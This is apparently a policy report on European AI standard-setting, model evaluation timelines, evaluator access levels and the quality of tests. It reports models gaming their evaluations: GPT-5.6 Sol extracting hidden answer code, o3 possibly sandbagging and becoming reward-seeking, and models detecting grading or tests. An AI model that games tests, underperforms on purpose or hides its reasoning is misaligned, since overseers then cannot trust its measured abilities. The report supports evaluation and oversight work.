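The draft of EN 18286 failed its enquiry, which closed at the end of January 2026, because too few national bodies voted for it and the countries in favour had too small a share of the population. ETUC counted 1,288 comments. The project editor proposed an answer to each one, and the working group set aside five days in March to discuss the answers still in dispute. The draft then passed its formal vote, and CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard in July.

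So the enquiry was a real check, at least for this draft. But EN 18286 covers quality management, while the six drafts for the small group concerned trustworthiness, datasets and bias, so we can't tell from its history whether a small drafting group produces worse texts.

It does show where the time went:

| Stage of EN 18286 | Period | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|
| Request and drafting | May 2023 to October 2025 | 29 months |
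| Public enquiry | Late 2025 to January 2026 | 3 months |
| Answering comments and formal vote | February to mid-June 2026 | 4 to 5 months |
| Adoption | Mid-June to mid-July 2026 | 1 month |
| Assessment and citation | Mid-July to mid-October 2026 | 3 months |

More than two-thirds of the 41 months had passed before the public saw a complete draft. Even if the draft had passed its enquiry, skipping the formal vote would have saved only about four or five months. The small drafting group was a more promising way to save time because it addressed the longest stage, but it left most experts out of the writing.

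EN 18286 was nevertheless quick for a harmonised standard. CEN-CENELEC cites a European Commission evaluation that found harmonised standards took an average of 6.1 years from request to citation in 2024, including 1.2 years after publication. EN 18286 took 3.4 years, including only three months after publication. The Commission says that having officials at JTC 21's meetings helps it spot problems early that would otherwise make it reject a finished standard.

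### Sixteen more months for high-risk systems

The other standards in the request are not ready. The table gives the last status that ETUC or Portail Qualité reported for the main drafts. The European Parliament still listed all of them as in development in October 2026.

| Draft | Subject | Last reported position |
|---|---|---|
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | Sent to the Commission before its enquiry, by February |
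| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency and human oversight | Sent to the Commission by February, later split into three parts |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | Due to go to the Commission around February |
| prEN 18283 and prEN 18284 | Bias; quality and governance of datasets | Due to go to the Commission by 15 June |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | In development in July |
| prEN 18285 | Conformity assessment | In development in July |

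ETUC wrote in February that the work had sped up significantly since December, so the emergency measures may have helped. But most of these standards will probably miss the late 2026 target too.

The EU has already postponed parts of the AI Act and gave the missing standards as one reason. The Council gave final approval to the amendment in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems such as hiring tools from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in products that already have their own safety laws from August 2027 to August 2028.

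In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the changes are mostly cosmetic and only give the EU more time. Raposo mainly objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, which a later deadline doesn't fix. People who support those demands also have reason to be unhappy, because a job applicant whom a faulty hiring tool rejects in early 2027 won't have the protections that the original Act promised for August 2026.

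The Code of Practice appeared a few weeks before GPAI model providers' duties began in August 2025, which let the EU keep to its timetable rather than postpone those duties.

### A proposal to cut six years to four

Slow standard-setting is a problem well beyond AI. It is on a list of the "Terrible Ten" barriers to the EU's single market, according to the European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2026). In October 2026 the European Commission proposed a new standardisation regulation, which it estimates would cut the average time to develop a standard from six years to four.

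According to EUbusiness, the proposal would set clearer deadlines for standards the Commission requests and clarify when the Commission may write common specifications itself as a fallback. Standards bodies would have stronger duties to include small firms, civil society, academics and public authorities, and the public would have free access to standards developed under EU law. The proposal would accept interim documents and, under certain conditions, outside specifications.

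For GPAI models, the averages are less encouraging than they sound. Suppose the Commission asked JTC 21 for an evaluation standard in January 2027.

| Assumed pace | Date of citation |
|---|---|
| The 2024 average of 6.1 years | Early 2033 |
| The proposed average of four years | January 2031 |
| The same pace as EN 18286 | June 2030 |
| Drafting in nine months, like the Code, then the same later stages as EN 18286 | October 2028 |

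EN 18286 has already beaten the four-year target under the old rules, so reaching the new average would not by itself make JTC 21 faster. The last row is optimistic, since experts would have to agree on disputed matters such as minimum elicitation. It is still possible, because JTC 21 could start from the Code's safety chapter, and most of the time that could be saved is in drafting.

The provisions on outside specifications and interim documents could make a bigger difference. A provider might be able to use a shorter text on topics such as sample sizes and reporting while JTC 21 was still debating elicitation. Clearer deadlines will help less unless missing one has consequences. CEN and CENELEC missed two deadlines for the AI Act, and the main effect was on the law's timetable. A credible threat that the Commission would write the rules itself might make them work faster.

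Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, welcomes the proposal on behalf of OpenForum Europe, which promotes open-source software. One weakness of the current rules, Adach writes, is that they adapt poorly to fast-moving technologies, especially software. Small firms are more cautious. SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), co-signed by two other business associations, supports the aims but calls for stronger representation of small and medium-sized firms. The proposal is not yet law, so even a GPAI request made in early 2027 would probably begin under the current rules.

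### What happens to a fixed test

How much these delays matter depends on how fast the models change. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task that it completes half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, published in November 2026, METR reported that time horizons on its largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. If that rate continued for *t* months, the time horizon would grow by a factor of:

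2^(*t*/3.6)

After 12 months this is 2^3.33, or about 10.

| Delay | Growth in task length at this rate |
|---|---|
| 9 months, the time it took to draft the Code | 6-fold |
| 12 months, the task force's planned interval between updates | 10-fold |
| 41 months, from request to citation for EN 18286 | 2,700-fold |
| 4 years, the proposed average | 10,000-fold |
| 6 years, roughly the 2024 average | 1,000,000-fold |

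Public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's newer, harder tasks. Suppose a standard published today used a fixed set of tasks, the longest of which took a skilled person 100 hours. At the rate of progress METR has measured, a model would complete half of those longest tasks in less than seven months, and the test would soon stop distinguishing between strong models. Adding tasks of up to 1,000 hours would keep the test useful for only one more year.

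This calculation shows only that, at the current rate, a list of tasks would be out of date before a European committee could publish it. It isn't a forecast. A 10,000-fold increase from 27 hours is 270,000 hours, or about 135 years of full-time work for one person. No evaluator could time people on such a task, so the measure would stop working long before then. The trend could also slow if money or computing power ran short, or speed up if AI took over more AI research. And a model that can do software tasks ten times as long isn't ten times as dangerous, or even necessarily better at biology.

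Anthropic dropped its automated tests of AI research skill because models were beating the best human scores.

### Whether rules of procedure last longer

Supporters of the European route reply that JTC 21 could standardize the testing procedure and leave out the tasks. That works only if procedures go out of date more slowly than tasks do.

Some evaluation rules don't go out of date as models improve. The margin of error for 119 correct answers out of 198 will be the same in 2033. A requirement to choose the decision rule before seeing the score, or to report the number of attempts, doesn't depend on how capable the model is. JTC 21 could spend years writing such rules without their becoming obsolete, though regulators would have to manage without them until it finished.

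Procedures often contain numbers, however, and these can go out of date almost as quickly as tasks. The Code treats 20 business days as enough for most evaluations. That is 160 hours of work for one person at eight hours a day, so an evaluator can still ask someone to complete a 27-hour task for comparison. If METR's trend continued, the longest tasks that models could do half the time would pass 160 hours in about nine months. Evaluators would then have to collect the human results in advance, use shorter tasks or take longer. The one-million-token limit in Anthropic's RNA test could also become too low if later models made good use of ten million.

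Fixed testing intervals also don't adjust when progress speeds up or slows down. Anthropic's policy once required new tests every three months and later every six. At METR's rate, the time horizon (the length of tasks models can complete) grows 1.8-fold in three months and 3.2-fold in six. A rule that required a new test after a set increase in measured ability would adjust to the pace of progress.

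Even a rule without numbers can fail if companies start using models differently. For example, a requirement to test each model before its public release doesn't address the danger from a model that a company uses internally for months. Evaluators published AEF-1 in December 2025, and nine months later they were already asking for further conditions because some of them were about to work inside the companies.

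The reply is therefore about half right, because statistical and reporting rules could remain useful even if the process is slow, while time limits, computing budgets and minimum elicitation effort need a body that can change them at least once a year. EN 18286 leaves such figures to the provider, which keeps the standard current but means there is no common rule. Alternatively, JTC 21 could write the lasting rules and a faster body could maintain the figures, but the Commission's limits on references to outside documents would make this hard to combine with a presumption of conformity.

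### What speed costs

A body that writes standards quickly has less time to hear objections. EN 18286 attracted 1,288 comments, some of which presumably pointed out real mistakes. If the draft had narrowly passed its enquiry, the emergency rules would have deferred those comments to the next version. Companies could meanwhile have gained a presumption of conformity by following a text with known faults, unless the Commission refused to cite it.

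But mistakes also last longer when a standard's author works slowly. Suppose an evaluation standard left out a requirement for more than one attempt at each task. A developer could correct its own policy in a few weeks. Under the Code, the error might remain until the next review, up to two years later, unless the AI Office made an emergency update. Correcting a harmonised standard would take about 15 months even if the drafting took only three, assuming the later stages took as long as they did for EN 18286. A quick first draft is therefore much less risky when its author can also revise it quickly.

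Frequent revision has a drawback too, since results from different versions are hard to compare. When Anthropic updated the software for its virology benchmark, two models swapped places in the ranking. A standard-setter could reduce this problem by publishing new versions on a fixed date and having providers test one model under both the old and new rules.

Fast revision also makes it easier to weaken a rule just before it would apply. Anthropic changed its CB-2 threshold in May without giving outsiders a chance to object first, which a month's notice would have done. At METR's rate, the time horizon grows by about a fifth in a month, much less than it would grow in the 29 months that passed before EN 18286 was ready for public comment.

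## Who has the technical expertise and access to models

A candidate that can write a standard quickly still has to know what to put in it. An evaluation standard takes four kinds of expertise:

- **Elicitation:** getting a model to show its full ability
- **Measurement:** designing a test, choosing controls and allowing for chance
- **Knowledge of the risk:** biology, computer security or people's rights, depending on the test
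- **Drafting:** turning good practice into rules that a regulator can enforce

No candidate is strong in all four.

| Candidate | Elicitation | Measurement | Knowledge of the risk | Drafting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers | Strong | Mixed | Strong on biology and security | Weak |
| Independent evaluators | Strong | Mixed | Strong on biology and security | Fair |
| CEN and CENELEC | Weak | Fair | Strong on consumers' and workers' rights | Strong |
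| ISO and IEC | Weak | Strong on software testing | Fair | Strong, but not written for EU law |
| Public task force | Depends on whom it hires | Probably strong | Depends on whom it hires | Fair, judging by the Code |

Developers and evaluators are best at elicitation because they do it as part of their work. JTC 21 has not yet shown this skill, and the testing clause in the draft of EN 18286 doesn't mention elicitation. But the consumer groups and trade unions on the committee know how products affect people and how employers treat them, which matters in tests for discrimination or manipulation.

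JTC 21's main advantage is in drafting standards. Its experts have to match each clause to a legal requirement, and officials check the result. The European Commission says that when it relied on outside consultants for these checks, standards commonly ran into quality problems late in the process. For AI standards, the Commission uses its own staff from the AI Office and the Joint Research Centre.

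Evaluators have found it hard to write enforceable access requirements. The standard in their checklist, AEF-1, is "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated", and in the Code of Practice it is "appropriate" access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that neither document specifies when an evaluator needs a particular kind of access, so a company and an evaluator could disagree and both claim to comply.

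### What each level of access can show

Charnock and colleagues describe the possible levels:

| Level | What the evaluator can do | What the evaluator can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| None before release | Test the public product | Little about the model's full ability, because safeguards may hide it |
| Black-box | Send queries and read answers, sometimes with the model's reasoning or without its safeguards | That the model has an ability, if it succeeds |
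| Grey-box | Also fine-tune the model, see how likely it was to choose each word, and view some of its internal activity | A more reliable upper limit on its abilities |
| White-box | Also view and change all of its internal activity, and design new kinds of training | Whether it has abilities or aims that its answers don't reveal |

With any access at all, an evaluator can prove that a model has an ability by getting it to succeed. It is much harder to show that a model lacks one, and deeper access mostly helps with that. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 attempts. An evaluator who collects 1,000 answers will probably never see it, because the chance of missing it every time is:

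(1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.90

With grey-box access, the evaluator can use the probabilities of the answer's words to calculate how likely the model is to give that answer. The difference matters because millions of users would find the answer sooner or later.

Deeper access also has risks. An evaluator who can see these probabilities may be able to work out the model's size and design, and one with white-box access might reconstruct part of the model. Charnock and colleagues think companies can usually manage these risks by keeping the model on their own servers and giving evaluators restricted tools.

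Evaluators also need time, and they need information such as what the training data covered and how the company ran its own tests. Outside evaluators had only about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025. Charnock and colleagues think evaluators with three weeks or less usually lack time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. A four-week evaluation has a drawback too, because the company may change the model in the meantime and release a version the evaluators didn't test.

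Charnock and colleagues combine all this into three access levels. AL1 gives black-box access and minimal information, and might suit a minor update. AL2 gives grey-box access and might suit a model with a significant jump in ability. AL3 gives white-box access and might suit a model whose release depends on the result. A standard could turn these suggestions into rules, for example by requiring fine-tuning access for 20 business days whenever a model's scores rise by a stated amount.

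The Commission may get more access than any other evaluator. Its draft rules of March 2026 would let it inspect a model's weights and the computers that run it, with any level of access the provider's employees have. It could also make the provider switch off logs that might track the tests. Writing for the Future of Life Institute, Uuk (2026) welcomed these powers in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, but wanted the rules to make clear that the powers cover versions of the model without safeguards.

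### From o3 to GPT-5.6 Sol

Uuk's main example is METR's preliminary evaluation of OpenAI's o3 in April 2025. METR wrote that its setup was "not robust to sandbagging by the model", so METR could not rule out deliberate underperformance. It also lacked some information it needed to interpret its findings. Uuk argues that METR could not have detected sandbagging without seeing the model's internal reasoning.

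Developers have given METR much more access since then. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test their most capable internal models and read their raw reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Each company could still have withdrawn without the public finding out. METR also acknowledged that its need for good relationships with companies had affected some of its decisions, including which redactions it challenged.

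In June 2026, METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol with the model's raw reasoning and a "railfree" version. It had much of what it had lacked with o3, but still couldn't get a reliable measurement, because the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended on how it treated these attempts:

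| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

METR didn't consider any of these figures robust. It used other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and the general trend to conclude that the model was not far beyond its rivals. A standard could at least have specified which row METR should report first, but only people who know how models cheat could have made the tasks harder to cheat on.

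Even evaluators who can read a model's raw reasoning can miss some of what affects its behaviour, because the model may not write everything down. Anthropic monitored the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 during training and found signs that the model was aware of being graded in about 5% of sampled episodes, even where neither the prompt nor its written reasoning mentioned grading.

### Watching o3 change during training

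That finding comes from a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, which also shows what evaluators can learn from unfinished models. The study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), examined whether training had taught o3 to seek high scores from its grader, the automated process that scores a model's answers in training. This is hard to test because a model that seeks high scores and one that follows its developers' intentions behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers intend.

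The researchers therefore changed the model's beliefs by fine-tuning two copies on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded completing tasks and OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, while in the other's these preferences were reversed. Both copies then did coding tasks that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

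| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completing the task | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The version from late in training based its behavior far more on its beliefs about what the grader wanted. To find this out, the researchers needed to fine-tune versions from several stages of the same training run, all from before any safety training. White-box access to only the finished model would not have shown the trend. The study doesn't show whether the released o3 underperformed in METR's tests, because OpenAI trained that model further.

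The researchers first gave models documents about only one authority's preferences. They tried this test on models they had deliberately trained to please a known authority, and it failed to identify the right one. For instance, when a model trained to please OpenAI's leaders was given documents saying that EU law required a certain coding style, it inferred that the leaders wanted that style too. The researchers then set two authorities' preferences against each other, and the new test identified the right authority for all three trained models on a set of short programming tasks.

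Someone drafting a standard without this experience might well have prescribed the first design. But the researchers published its failure, so a committee can now avoid that design without access to o3. They also developed and checked the method on gpt-oss-120b, whose weights anyone can download.

### Grading by hand

Expertise can affect what an evaluation finds even when evaluators need no special access to the models. In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) explain in *We tried to automate Epoch* that most benchmarks use tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models for them. Epoch's tasks required models to gather context and use tools, and its staff judged the results by the standard they apply to colleagues.

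The leaders in October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. Epoch published results for newer models in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Kelly Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models in that round met the employee standard, although two lead Epoch's index of benchmark scores. The index ranks models but doesn't show whether any of them is good enough for a particular job.

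Grading by hand is slow, so such tests tend to be small, which makes them a weak basis for comparing two models. Suppose one model beat another by an average of 15 points over 11 tasks, and the difference varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points. The standard error would be 25/√11, or about 7.5 points, and with so few tasks the 95% margin of error would be about 17 points, which is larger than the 15-point gap.

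The result also depends on the kind of work. The firm SemiAnalysis worked with 14 specialist partners to make a larger test, with 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, biology and finance. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but rated it poor at software engineering. A regulator comparing models' capabilities would therefore first have to specify the kind of work.

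### 153 novices in a laboratory

Biology benchmarks have a similar weakness, because they test knowledge and short tasks on a screen. By 2025 the best models were beating experts on several of them. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such models helped people with little laboratory experience do real laboratory work.

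Researchers randomly assigned 153 people, mostly undergraduates, to two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but not AI models. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that block dangerous requests. Everyone had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks related to making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received safety training but no scientific instructions, and the judges didn't know who had used AI.

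The preregistered main measure was completing three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production. Four people with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%). Neither this difference nor the difference on any single task was statistically significant.

That doesn't show that the models were useless. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. By a standard calculation, it had an 80% chance of detecting one only if AI had roughly tripled the completion rate, to a little over 20%. Other measures were more favourable to AI:

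| Measure | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Completed cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed cell culture, among people who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, more people reached the step with AI than without it. Across all the tasks combined, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62.

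A developer could quote the first row as reassurance, and a critic could quote the third as a warning. Registering the main measure in advance stops researchers from choosing between these results afterwards. A standard could require this of every human uplift study, along with a minimum number of participants. Setting that minimum would need advice from biologists on how often novices fail without help.

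The trial also shows that elicitation is closely tied to knowledge of the subject. Participants got useful step-by-step instructions for cell culture but struggled with cloning, where the models often gave them wrong sequences and materials. A specialist would have noticed more of these mistakes. The result therefore applies to novices using mid-2025 models and provides little evidence about the well-funded experts described in Anthropic's CB-2 threshold.

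### Specialists' own mistakes

Specialists have also produced many weak tests. In its latest reviews of other people's benchmarks, Epoch verified one, found three flawed and could not judge four others because they came with too little information (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Fernandez-Llorca, 2025) reviews about 100 studies from the previous decade on problems such as biased data, leaked questions, poor documentation and a failure to separate real differences from noise. Many benchmarks also test a model once, in text, although people use models in long exchanges and with images and other software.

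A more basic problem is construct validity, which means that a test measures what its makers say it measures. A benchmark for "reasoning" might mostly reward memory, for example. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) makes eight recommendations to benchmark designers, including:

- define the ability, and measure only that
- choose tasks that represent it fairly
- prepare for questions to leak into training data
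- use statistical methods to compare models
- examine the errors that models make
- explain why the test supports the claim

Most of these could go into a standard almost unchanged, since none depends on a particular model. Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who has written a book on benchmarks, considers them fundamentally broken but fixable, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026).

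The UK AI Security Institute's paper *Lessons from a Chimp* criticises tests of whether AI models scheme, comparing them with earlier research on whether apes could learn language. Mayne, in *AI Safety Researchers Should Care About Eval Quality*, says the paper advises researchers to avoid relying on anecdotes, include suitable control conditions, define the concept being tested and not exaggerate their findings. If a model behaves badly in a test because it was following instructions, for instance, the result is poor evidence that it would scheme on its own.

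Some researchers said the paper described problems they had known about for years, and others said privately that it missed the point. Mayne thinks few people would dispute the paper's advice, but that they disagree about how far it applies to scheming research and how much the quality of a test matters.

Some researchers defend alarming demonstrations by arguing that they attract money and talent to AI safety. Mayne suspects that this is true in the short run, but argues that exaggeration can damage the field's credibility, send money to the wrong problems and make progress harder to measure. A single example can show that a model is capable of something dangerous, but researchers need controls and repeated trials to show how often the model would do it. A standard should therefore make evaluators state whether they are claiming that a model can do something or how often it would.

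The study of o3 does much of what the institute advises. Højmark and colleagues defined reward-seeking, compared opposite conditions and tested their method on models with known aims. They also labelled their most striking transcripts as cherry-picked. Even so, they found that models could sometimes recognise a test for reward-seeking and give the answer they predicted the evaluator wanted.

### Recruiting for a committee

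JTC 21 could probably find statisticians, since universities employ many and their work wouldn't require secret information. People with recent experience of eliciting dangerous abilities from models are much rarer. Most of them work for developers, government institutes or a few evaluation organisations, and JTC 21 would ask them to contribute unpaid. For a small nonprofit, sending an expert to long meetings could mean postponing an evaluation.

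Uuk proposes a compromise for the experts who will test models for the Commission, and standards bodies could copy it. Until August 2028, people could join directly from a model provider if they gave up their current ties. After that, anyone with a conflict of interest from the previous 12 months would be excluded. The EU's medicines agency is stricter. It bars experts who worked for the drug industry in the past three years, but it can recruit from a much larger profession.

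Public bodies can also get expertise from outside evaluators. METR provides technical assistance to the European AI Office and works with the UK institute. JTC 21 could invite evaluators to help with the clauses on elicitation, and the Commission could pay for their time, as it already does for consumer and worker groups.

Confidentiality is harder to solve. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI could legally stop it from publishing conclusions that depended on private information. A METR employee on JTC 21 might know from such work that a proposed rule would fail, but be unable to tell the committee why. Providers could agree to let evaluators privately share what they learn about evaluation methods with the people writing standards. Confidentiality would be less of a problem for the public task force that Paskov and colleagues propose, because its members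 would have their own access to models.

### What the author of a standard needs to see

Writing a good standard usually takes less access than running a good test. The author needs to know what goes wrong in tests, and can often learn this from people who have run them:

| Rule | What its author needs |
|---|---|
| How to report a margin of error | Statistics |
| How to count cheating | Statistics and examples of cheating, such as METR's |
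| How hard to try in elicitation | Recent practice with strong models |
| Which access an evaluator must have | Evidence of what each level reveals, and advice on security |
| How to test for hidden aims | Results from unfinished models, which only developers can supply |

Standards authors can get some of the practice they need without a developer's permission, because anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model and examine its internal activity. According to Mantell and Stewart, the best of these models score about as well on cybersecurity as the best closed models did six to seven months earlier. A committee could therefore ask two teams to follow its draft on the same open-weight model. If the teams got very different results, the draft would need more detail. This test would catch vague instructions, but not problems that appear only in newer models.

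Whoever sets the standards can also require developers to explain what they know. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) proposes that developers publish and defend the assumptions behind their tests, and that outside experts review their justifications. A developer that relied on a biology test would have to argue that it had considered every important threat, that a model which failed the test could not do the real task, and that its staff had drawn out the model's full ability. A committee could write that rule without seeing the model, but the reviewers would need enough access to check the justifications.

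Barnett and Thiergart think developers may be able to defend the last assumption for misuse, if testers get better tools than the public does. They see no clear way to defend it for a model that might act on its own, because the model could sandbag, or underperform on purpose. Evaluators may therefore be unable to comply with a rule that required them to rule out sandbagging completely. An enforceable rule could require them to state which checks they made, what access they had, and which kinds of underperformance they could have missed.
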